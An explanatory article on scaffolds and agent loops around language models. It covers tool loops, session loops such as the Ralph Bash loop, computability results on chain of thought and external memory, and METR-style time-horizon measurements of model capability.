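# Language models in open-ended loops: whether deciding to continue adds capability

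## How a loop around a language model works and how it decides to continue

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Each request produces a stretch of text, and then the model stops. For longer tasks, programmers wrap the model in an outer loop, a program that calls it repeatedly. The program carries out any action the model's output requests, adds the result to the text, and uses the output in deciding whether to call the model again. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way.

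Programmers use "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably for the code around the model. The website AISafety.info defines a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. The term usually excludes changes to the network itself, such as further training.

People who build these systems disagree about whether the loop gives a system abilities it lacks within any single request, or only gives an already capable network the opportunity to act. The answer depends on what one request contains, what carries over to the next, and what determines whether there will be another.

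### From a forward pass to a single call

A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. The text enters as tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. As a teaching notebook from Tufts University explains, the tokens pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, normalization layers and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it. A function called softmax then turns the network's raw scores into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

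Each run of the network yields one token, so even a short sentence takes a loop. The tutorial *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* shows the whole procedure in a few lines of code, which run the network, append the most probable token to the input, and repeat. In its example, the input "not all heroes wear" leads to "capes". Most systems pick the next token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, but the cycle is the same.

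This innermost loop has its own continuation decision. Models learn in training to emit a special stop token when an answer is complete, and the surrounding software ends generation when that token appears. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the other ways a response can end: the response reaches the caller's length limit, it contains a stop string the caller chose, the model calls a tool, the model declines the request, or the text fills the context window. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can use for one call. This limit includes both input and output, so a long prompt leaves less room for the answer (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

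A single call is one request to a model, which generates tokens until it emits a stop token or reaches a limit. It may involve many thousands of forward passes. The boundary is less clear in commercial products. Anthropic's servers, for example, can run some tools, such as web search, inside one request, with a default limit of ten iterations before the request pauses. This looks like one call from outside, although the model has worked through several rounds of new material. Such tools have to be switched off in any comparison of one call with many.

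Researchers also use the word "looped" for language models that repeat a shared block of layers several times inside one forward pass, before producing a token. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, write each repetition as $h^{(t)} = F_\theta(h^{(t-1)})$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the text and $F_\theta$ is the repeated block. They found that looped networks generally do better than ordinary ones on tasks that need several tool calls. But no tool runs and no new text arrives between repetitions. This kind of looping is part of the network's design, and a looped network can be used with or without an outer loop.

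### The tool loop

The commonest outer loop is the tool loop. The scaffold sends the model a task together with descriptions of the tools it may request, such as reading a file or running a command. If the output contains a request, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. If it contains none, the loop ends. In about ten lines:

```
transcript = [instructions, tool_descriptions, task]
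calls = 0
while calls < cap:
    output = model(transcript)        # one single call
    calls = calls + 1
    transcript.append(output)
    if not output.tool_requests:      # the continuation decision
        return output
    for request in output.tool_requests:
        transcript.append(run(request))
return "stopped at the cap"
```

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates this cycle with a small bug fix, in which the model has to repair the failing tests for a file called `auth.ts`. In the first turn, the model requests the test command, and the scaffold runs it and appends the report, which shows three failures. In the second turn, the model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and its test file, and the scaffold appends those too. In the third turn, the model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and another run of the tests, and all three pass. The model's fourth output is a sentence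 reporting the fix, with no tool request, so the loop ends. A cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit.

Much of this did not need a loop. A person could have pasted the test report and both files into one prompt, and one call could have returned the corrected code. The loop saved the person that work, and the model's output selected what to fetch. But the rerun in turn three gave evidence from outside the model that the edit worked, whereas a call without tools can only predict a test result.

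The model keeps nothing between calls. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the company's command-line agent, in which each iteration is exactly one call and the model receives the full conversation every time: the instructions, the task, and all earlier tool requests and results. Bolin reports that Codex also resends everything, so that OpenAI's servers don't have to store the conversation. If every turn adds about $k$ tokens, the $n$th request carries about $nk$ tokens, and $n$ requests together carry about $kn^2/2$. Providers reuse the computation for the unchanged beginning of each request, so the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square.

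Bolin notes that an agent could still fill the context window by making hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message. Codex and Claude Code both handle this by compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the older part of the transcript with something shorter, such as a summary, once it passes some threshold. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request.

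### The session loop and Ralph

A session loop extends that advice by keeping everything important in files. Each session is a complete tool loop that starts with an empty transcript. It reads the saved files, does some work, updates the files and ends, and an outer program starts the next one. Anthropic's reason for working this way, quoted in VentureBeat, is that most complex projects do not fit in one context window and every new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic used an initializer agent to set up the environment, followed by a coding agent that makes a little progress in each session and leaves artifacts for the next.

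The state of the system is whatever survives from one call to the next. In a tool loop, the state is mostly the transcript, plus any files the tools have changed. In a session loop, it is almost entirely files, and it can outlast the program that wrote it. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. The scaffold records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world, so after a crash the program can run again, skip the completed steps and rebuild its state from the record.

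The barest session loop in wide use is one line long. Geoffrey Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named the technique after a character in *The Simpsons* and gave it as a command for Bash, a standard program for running commands:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The colon is a Bash command that always succeeds, so the loop's condition never fails. On each pass, Bash feeds the same prompt file to a coding agent, waits for the agent to exit, and starts it again with an empty context. Dex (2026) dates the post to July 2025 in *A Brief History of Ralph* and records that the original line called a different agent, Amp. Huntley was using the loop to build a new programming language, Cursed.

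The prompt tells the model to study a folder of specifications and a to-do list, `fix_plan.md`, and to pick the most important item. The model must search the existing code before changing anything, because a common failure is that it misses finished work and writes it again. It then implements the item, runs the tests for that part of the code, updates the list and commits the change to Git, the version-control system. It records anything it has learned about how to build the project in another file, `AGENT.md`. Huntley insists on one item per loop because, he says, results get worse as more of the context window (about 170,000 tokens, by his estimate) fills up. He relaxes the rule as a project matures, and his later prompt for Cursed asks for ten items.

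Huntley uses the word "backpressure" for anything that rejects bad code, such as tests, a strict type system, static analysers or security scanners. Backpressure affects which changes stay in the project. Neither it nor anything the model writes affects whether the loop continues, because Bash never inspects the output. Ralph therefore falls just outside the strict definition of an outer loop, since it always continues until a person interrupts it. Huntley describes watching the output stream for bad patterns and deleting the to-do list many times. He also sometimes wakes to a codebase that no longer compiles, and must then choose between resetting it and writing new prompts to rescue it.

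Admirers of the loop disagree about why something so crude works. Dev Interrupted's newsletter issue *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* credits its stubbornness, and describes a loop that feeds the model's output, including errors, back in until the right answer appears. The command actually feeds in the same prompt every time, and earlier output reaches the next session only if it was saved to a file. Dex thinks the benefit comes from cutting work into small pieces, each with its own fresh context, and not from running forever. If Dex is right, the loop helps because of how it manages state, and the decision to continue hardly matters.

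### Where the continuation decision can sit

In a plain tool loop, the model decides whether to continue, and the run ends when it produces an output without a tool call. Scaffolds often add a fixed cap. Atlassian limits its workplace agent's loop to 150 iterations. Anthropic lets developers cap turns or spending but sets no default limit on either.

A verifier is anything that checks the work, such as a script that runs the tests or a second model, and it can take over the decision to continue. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents a command that uses a second model. The user states a condition, and after every turn a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and judges the condition met, not yet met, or impossible. A verdict of "not yet met" starts another turn, with the verifier's reason as guidance. The second model cannot run commands or open files,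 so it judges only what the transcript shows.

A person can also decide whether to continue by reading the result and either writing another prompt or stopping. Many working systems combine several of these methods.

In *The Coming Loop* (2026), Armin Ronacher, a programmer who builds such tools, distinguishes two loops by how each determines that the work is finished. In the loop inside a coding agent, the model signals that it has finished and a person reviews the work. In the harness loop outside it, the harness determines whether to continue after the model has signaled that it is done. He argues that the signal the harness uses need not be objective, as long as it is useful enough to drive another iteration. According to Ronacher, the harness can then continue the same session, inject a new message, start a fresh session with modified context, or pass the task to another machine.

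A loop must determine both whether to call the model again and what the next call receives, though discussions of "the loop" tend to merge the two. The decision to continue is a yes or a no, while the input to the next call can run to many thousands of tokens. The rule that produces this input, called the orchestration policy, turns the current state and the latest output into the next state. Two systems can make identical continuation decisions and perform very differently because one passes better notes to the next call.

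### Three meanings of "open-ended"

Writers call these loops open-ended in at least three senses, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

In one sense, a loop is open-ended if its program sets no limit in advance on the number of model calls. Ralph is open-ended in this sense, and so is a tool loop without a cap. Every real run ends when money or patience runs out, but arguments from computability theory depend on the program itself having no limit.

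A loop can also be open-ended because its task is too long for one model call. A capped loop can be open-ended in this sense, since 150 iterations may produce far more text than fits in one context window.

The most demanding sense comes from research on artificial life and evolution, where an open-ended process is one that keeps producing new and interesting things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave it a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be designs, programs or strategies. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error. The system shows novelty if

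$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and something harder to predict is always still to come. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system has both properties.

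A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels surprises the observer each time, but it fails the learnability condition because past channels don't help predict the next one. The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

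By this standard they judged that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed dataset will eventually stop surprising an observer who can model that dataset. But a model's output also depends on its context. They allowed that a system might continue to produce novelty if it kept adding new combinations to the context and checked them against some external measure of validity, which is an outer loop with a verifier.

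Repeating a loop does not by itself make its output open-ended. Anthropic warns developers that if a program sends a finished response back to the model with nothing added, the model may return an empty message of two or three tokens, and retrying does not help. A loop built that way could run without limit and never produce anything.

### Three views of what the loop adds

On one view, the loop adds a new kind of ability, so a system that can decide to continue can do things that no bounded call can. Dev Interrupted gives the popular version of this view, "the loop is the hero, not the model".

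A more sceptical view is that the loop only moves the unspecified part of the system into the specifications, the tests and the judgement of whoever oversees it. Huntley gives this view some support when he says that Ralph could not work without senior engineers to guide it.

The remaining view is that the trained model has the ability and the loop only lets the model act. This would fit the observation in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* that harnesses are built on assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

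## The case that a loop can compute what a single call cannot

The view that a loop adds a new kind of ability has its best support in the theory of computation. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) concluded that an external feedback loop widens the range of computations a language model can perform. With a loop and an outside memory, an existing model can run any algorithm, given enough time and space, a property called computational universality that the model lacks on its own. Programmers who built the first popular agents in 2023 described them in similar terms, with the model as the processor, the context window as its working memory and the scaffold as the program.

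This claim draws on complexity theory, which covers how much a model can compute in a given number of steps, and on computability theory, which covers what changes when nobody fixes that number in advance. The results from computability theory are firmer and closer to what an outer loop does.

### The limits of one forward pass

A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes every position in the text at once. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel computation without increasing the number of steps the network can do in sequence.

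Researchers make this precise by comparing the network to a circuit, a diagram of logic gates in which signals travel only from the inputs to the output. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1), and each gate may take any number of inputs.

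*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof that a forward pass falls within this class. Each operation inside a layer is replaced with a small circuit of constant depth, and the circuits are wired together. The number of layers is fixed, so the total depth is still constant. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over all $n$ positions. The proof allows the network about $\log n$ bits per number, which is enough to represent a position in the text. With only a constant number of bits, the network falls into a weaker class, $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which has no majority gates.

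Tracking a shuffle is an example of what this rules out. The input is a list of $n$ rearrangements of five cups in a row, such as "swap the first and third" or "move the last to the front", and the task is to give the final order. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the one before. This problem is among the hardest in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth may grow with $\log n$. Unless $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are the same class, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. A deep enough network can still handle every list up to a given length.

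### What intermediate steps add

The shuffle becomes easy if the model is allowed to write down the current order of the cups after each rearrangement, because the next step needs only that order and the next item on the list. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory) could track them with 120 states.

How much writing helps depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for several growth rates. Their results, with the case of no limit from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, are:

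| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | Every regular language, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Some fixed power of $n$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$ |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. $\mathsf{P}$ is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time polynomial in the input length. Logarithmically many steps add little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem where they would help, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter bound that keeps models limited to that many steps inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

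The three middle rows follow from limits that Merrill and Sabharwal proved on what a given number of tokens can achieve. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve after writing $t(n)$ tokens, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

A transformer that writes $t$ tokens can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Conversely, a machine with memory for about $t$ symbols can simulate the transformer, because it only has to store the tokens written so far and recompute each forward pass from scratch. A machine that saves its intermediate results can simulate the transformer in about $t^2+n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $t$ is polynomial in $n$, this number of steps is too.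 Combined with the first result, this means that transformers writing polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$.

The left-hand bound is the surprising one, because a transformer has no tape. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer writes one token per step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To recover the symbol at the current tape position, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves, finds the latest step at which the machine was in the same position, and reads the symbol written then.

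The lookup has to compare positions exactly, but attention produces averages, so a count $x$ appears at position $i$ as $x/i$. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a function $\phi$, built from the network's normalization layer, that maps the pair $(x/i, 1/i)$ to a vector of length one that depends only on $x$. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when the two counts are equal, so attention can pick out the matching step.

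Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for circuits. A constant-depth transformer with $T$ intermediate steps can compute anything a circuit of $T$ gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Adding numbers modulo a fixed base is easy to do in parallel, and a shallow network could learn it without intermediate steps. The other three tasks, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit, seem to require sequential steps. Networks with intermediate steps learned these with a few layers, while networks without them either needed many layers or failed.

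None of this requires an outer loop, because a model writes its intermediate tokens within a single call. The table therefore compares a forward pass with a call, not one call with a series of calls. The outer loop matters when the intermediate work will not fit in the context window, or when nobody can predict how much there will be.

### Assumptions and unproved separations

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealized transformer. It divides attention equally among only the best-matching positions, each position attends only to earlier ones, and the normalization is slightly more flexible than usual. Their upper limits hold without these conditions.

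A more serious difficulty is that a model whose precision or window grows with the input is a family of models, one for each input length, as Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position*. Companies deploy a single model with a fixed window and fixed precision. Results about families give useful estimates of the resources a task needs, but Cui and colleagues argue that they do not establish universality for any model in use.

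The separations between the rows of the table are also mostly conjectures. Mathematicians know that

$$\mathsf{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{P}$$

where $\mathsf{L}$ is the class of problems that need only logarithmic memory. Only the first inclusion is provably strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, list it as open whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ equals $\mathsf{P}$. A month later *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) still took it as an assumption that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot solve a version of the shuffling problem. If the classes turned out to be equal, these theorems would no longer show that intermediate steps extend what a transformer of constant depth can compute.

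With constant precision, however, the separation has been proved. Li and colleagues showed that such a network can solve only problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$ if it answers at once or after logarithmically many steps. With linearly many steps, it can recognise every regular language, including the five-cup shuffle, which is provably outside $\mathsf{AC}^0$. Constant precision is also closer to real hardware, which stores numbers in 16 or 32 bits, although the network's width in this result still grows slowly with input length.

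### Preset counts and loops that wait for a condition

The formal models behind most of the table require the number of intermediate tokens to be set in advance. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the results about arbitrary Turing machines depend instead on a special token that ends the computation whenever the model produces it. This is the difference between repeating a step a set number of times and repeating it until a condition holds.

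A search for a counterexample shows why it matters. Christian Goldbach once conjectured that every odd composite number is the sum of a prime and twice a square: $9 = 7 + 2\cdot 1^2$, for example, and $15 = 7 + 2\cdot 2^2$. Here are two programs that look for an exception:

```
# A preset count
for n in odd_composites_below(5000):
    if is_exception(n):
        return n
return "none below 5000"

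# Until a condition holds
n = 9
while not is_exception(n):
    n = next_odd_composite(n)
return n
```

The program with a preset count always finishes, and it finds no exception below 5,000. The open-ended program finds 5,777, which is not a prime plus twice a square. A limit of 6,000 would have been enough, but only someone who already knew the answer could have chosen it with confidence. If the conjecture had been true, the open-ended search would have run forever, and a person watching it could not have told whether it would eventually stop.

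Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether a program halts or runs forever. Suppose a checker could do this correctly for every program. Someone could then write a program that runs this checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The result is wrong in either case, so no such checker exists.

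No program can compute a large enough cap on steps for every task. Each successful search ends after a finite number of steps, so some cap would have worked for it. But if a program could always calculate a large enough cap from a task's description, one could run the task up to that cap and see whether it had halted. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

A programming language that allows only loops with preset counts avoids endless runs, but it can't express every computation that halts. The same is true of any language whose programs always halt. If all the programs in such a language are numbered, a new program can take a number $n$, run program $n$ on the input $n$, and add 1 to the result. The new program always halts too, but it differs from every program on the list because it gives a different answer from program $n$ on the input $n$. Unlike most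 of the separations between steps, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

Without a cap, the tool loop from the previous section is a loop until a condition holds, because it continues until the model stops requesting tools. Atlassian's limit of 150 iterations makes it a loop with a preset maximum. A single call always has a preset maximum, because the context window limits its length.

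### Schuurmans's proof with an outside memory

A universal computer needs an open-ended loop and memory that can grow. Schuurmans supplied both with as little machinery as possible.

The design copies a conventional computer. The language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, is the processor. The memory is a dictionary that stores strings and numbers under names. One entry, `op`, holds the next prompt. In simplified form, the loop is:

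```
while memory["op"] != "halt":
    prompt = fill_in(memory["op"], memory)
    output = model(prompt)
    store_assignments(output, memory)
```

The scaffold fetches the prompt, inserts any stored values the prompt refers to, calls the model, and stores any assignments in the output. The output usually includes a new value for `op`, so the model's text selects the next prompt and determines when the loop ends.

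Schuurmans used this loop to simulate a universal Turing machine, one that can run any other Turing machine from a description on its tape. The machine has 15 states and two tape symbols, and Schuurmans wrote one short prompt for each state. Suppose the machine is in state A at cell 42, which contains a 0. The scaffold inserts the 0 into the prompt for state A. The prompt gives a default result and a different one to use if the symbol is 1, and the model has to work out which applies and repeat it. Given the correct output, the scaffold writes 0 in the cell, adds 1 to the position and loads the prompt for state B, so the next call starts at cell 43.

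Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but in one state the Turing machine does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so a run of any length uses only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 through the model with random sampling turned off and got the correct output each time. The rest of the proof is by induction. If the dictionary matches the machine's tape before a cycle and the model's output is correct, the dictionary still matches afterwards.

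The scaffold, rather than the model, might be doing the computing. Cui and colleagues observe that if a scaffold can run Python programs, the system is universal regardless of which model it uses. To avoid this, Schuurmans allowed the scaffold only operations that a finite automaton can perform, such as matching simple text patterns and adding 1 to a number. Neither this restricted scaffold nor the model is universal alone, but together they are if they have a dictionary that can grow without limit.

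### The proof with 2,027 rules

Schuurmans later judged that the pattern matching still did some of the model's work. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed both the pattern matching and the dictionary, leaving only a string of symbols that can be longer than the context window. The model reads the symbols at the front of the string and adds its output to the end, and the window moves forward by one symbol.

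This procedure matches a Lag system, a simple model of computation from the 1960s. If every rule moves the first symbol to the end, the string `a b c d` becomes `b c d a`, then `c d a b`, like a ring turning past the model. Other rules change a symbol as it passes. Schuurmans and colleagues translated the same 15-state Turing machine into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each of which maps the first two symbols to one or two new ones. They then put all the rules in a single system prompt (standing instructions at the start of every call) and checked that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied each one correctly.

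Only 16 of the rules produce two symbols, but the proof depends on them because they let the string grow when the simulated machine reaches the end of its tape. Each call removes one symbol from the front of the string, so a system that always adds exactly one can never lengthen it. Such a system is no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine confined to the length of its input, which provably cannot compute everything an unrestricted one can.

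The construction is extremely slow. When the model replaces a symbol, it can also read the next one, so information passes easily to the left. Moving the machine's position one cell to the left takes $2n$ calls on a string of $n$ symbols. Moving it one cell to the right takes $n(n-1)^2+3n$ calls, because a marker has to travel all the way round the ring, together with a slower marker that advances once per lap. On a string of 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right.

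Schuurmans and colleagues describe the result as universal computation without external intervention. The model still needs an outer loop to store the string, move the window and resend the system prompt with every call, though this loop is about as simple as one can be. Cui and colleagues treat such a procedure as a form of context management, and argue that the choice of method is a central part of the system's computing power.

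The proof also requires very little of the model. By the same argument, a 4-gram model, which is a table for choosing the next token from the previous three, can simulate any Turing machine in this kind of loop. Even some untrained networks are universal, so universality cannot explain why a loop around a good model accomplishes more than a loop around a bad one.

### The finite-state reply

A sceptic can correctly point out that a language model has a fixed context window and so is only a finite automaton, however many times a program calls it. Schuurmans starts from this premise, and *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves it.

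The number of states is very large, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are

$$(10^5)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$$

ways to fill the window. Now run a deterministic loop in which the contents of the window are all that survives from one step to the next. Each context fixes the one that follows. If any context comes up a second time, everything after it repeats as well. The loop must therefore halt or start repeating within about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ steps. Choosing tokens with a pseudorandom generator does not escape the argument, because the generator also has a finite number of states.

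So a loop without outside memory is not universal, and its halting problem is solvable in principle. If the loop runs for more steps than there are possible contexts, it has repeated one and will never stop. Nobody will ever carry out that test, because the number of possible contexts far exceeds the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. A real loop can start repeating much earlier, as when a model keeps returning the same empty message.

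The sceptic's reply is also too broad, because physical computers are finite too, and by this standard none of them is universal. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 hold about two megabytes of information. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds thousands of times as much and has about $10^{38{,}500{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, but it is still a finite automaton, and so is an agent with a disk full of files. Programmers still treat laptops as universal because the limit comes from the amount of storage and not from the program, which can stay the same when they add more storage.

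An agent that works through files has the same property, because its owner can add another disk without changing the model or the scaffold. A system that keeps everything in the context window needs a larger window, which generally means a different or modified model. In practice, outside memory is useful simply because two megabytes is not much.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a longer window would not be enough by itself. They studied a single transformer that can read inputs of any length and write out its working, but whose numbers have fixed precision. Such a model cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. For example, the sums $1+1$, $1+1+1$ and so on all have different answers, but the model cannot tell all of them apart past some length, because the codes that mark each token's position eventually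 repeat and very small attention weights round to zero.

The same paper proves that a loop around finite-precision transformers is universal. One transformer picks the next operation, another carries it out, and simple tools update a memory and check whether to stop. A single transformer with suitable prompts can fill both roles. Each pass through the loop simulates one step of a Turing machine, so no single call has to handle a growing computation.

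### Which kinds of memory are enough

Cui and colleagues compared ways of handling a text that has outgrown the window, and found that only the richer methods can make a loop universal. If the scaffold keeps replacing old material with a short summary, the system has only a constant amount of working memory, so it remains a finite automaton even if it runs forever. If the scaffold instead appends one token for each one it drops, as in the Lag system without its 16 special rules, its memory can grow only in proportion to the input.

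Codex and Claude Code both summarise long conversations this way. They would belong to the weakest group if the transcript were their only memory, but they can also write files, read them later and change them.

Viriyasuthee found an intermediate case in agents that divide a task into subtasks. If an agent finishes each subtask before returning to the parent task, never revises earlier work, and has a limited number of subtasks per task, its memory is a stack, where only the most recently added item can be removed. The agent can check that brackets match at any depth of nesting, but it cannot check in general that a list consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs and then the same number of Cs. Viriyasuthee puts ReAct, an influential design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, in this category.

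Letting the agent either rewrite earlier results or look them up in a store that can grow restores universality. Either change also saves time. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so an agent working out the fifth number needs the fourth and the third, and to work out the fourth it needs the third again. Without a way to look up finished results, the agent repeats the work, and the repetition multiplies as the numbers get larger. For a set of $N$ results that depend on one another, Viriyasuthee estimates that an agent with only a stack takes up to about $2^N$ steps, while one that can move freely through its notes takes about $N^2$.

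Universality requires the decision to continue, but it also requires a memory that can grow and change. A loop with a fixed memory must eventually halt or repeat, even if it can run without limit. Unlimited storage is not enough either, because a loop with a preset number of calls always halts and so cannot perform some computations. Schuurmans's systems are universal because they have both an open-ended loop and this kind of memory.

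### Learnability, reliability and cost

As Merrill and Sabharwal point out about their own results, a proof that some transformer can perform a computation does not show that training will produce that transformer. Their constructions use weights chosen by hand, and training might never produce equivalent ones. Their upper limits still apply to any trained model, since no model can learn what it cannot express.

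Schuurmans avoided this problem by using existing models, but the 2023 system was brittle. Several models failed the test, and Flan-U-PaLM passed only with terse prompts. It could not reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, then that, otherwise the other", so Schuurmans used only "if this, then that". The same weakness ruled out a natural simulation of a smaller universal machine with six states and four symbols, which needs several conditions per state. Newer models handle such conditions easily, but the proofs still require every call to be correct. Whether errors in real loops build up or get corrected is a separate empirical question.

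Qiao and colleagues ran a small test of this, giving three models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. Each model either answered in a single call, with room to write out its reasoning, or worked in a loop. In the loop, it repeatedly picked one operation, worked it out in a separate call, and replaced it with the result until a single number was left. On expressions with 30 operations, the loop was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes did no better or worse, because every extra call was another chance to make a mistake.

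The types of error changed as well. Over the whole test, GLM4.5-air made 341 mathematical errors in single calls and 126 in the loop, but failures to finish or to follow the required format rose from 11 to 90. Thirty operations fit easily into one context window, so the theorem about unlimited inputs cannot explain the gain. More likely, the loop helped by making each call's task easier. This improved reliability, but a better model could be as reliable in a single call.

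The theorems also allow any polynomial number of steps, even when that is too many to run in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can determine whether one point in a network of one-way links is reachable from another by writing about $n^2$ tokens for an input of $n$ tokens, though they suspect that fewer might be enough. For an input of 100,000 tokens, that is ten billion tokens, which would take more than three years at 100 tokens per second. A conventional program could search a network of that size in well under a second.

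## How far models get in one pass and how far in a loop

The theorems concern tasks of unlimited length. To measure how long a task existing models can handle, researchers usually use the time a skilled person would take to do it. This scale works both for a model that answers at once and for an agent that runs for hours.

### Estimating a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now publishes time horizons for many of them.

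METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to do software, machine-learning and security tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

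Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is $h$, since the formula gives one half when $t = h$. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$, which is much shorter than $h$ when $\beta$ is small.

OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and gets mixed results on the rest.

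A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write the code in one go, while a person would write it in stages. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task, because separate calls could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another problem.

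### Answers without written reasoning

*Think Fast* (June 2026) used the same kind of estimate for models that must answer without writing anything first. It covered more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. On the short-answer questions, the whole answer is a single token, so the network has one forward pass to work it out. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had a horizon of about three minutes, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The best models' horizons had been doubling roughly once a year.

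Researchers later ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The method no longer worked well, because fitting a logistic curve requires tasks that the model mostly fails, and the suite had too few. On the short-answer questions, the fit put Astra's horizon at 2.5 hours for 50% success but only one minute for 80%. The curve is so flat that a task's length is a poor predictor of whether Astra will solve it.

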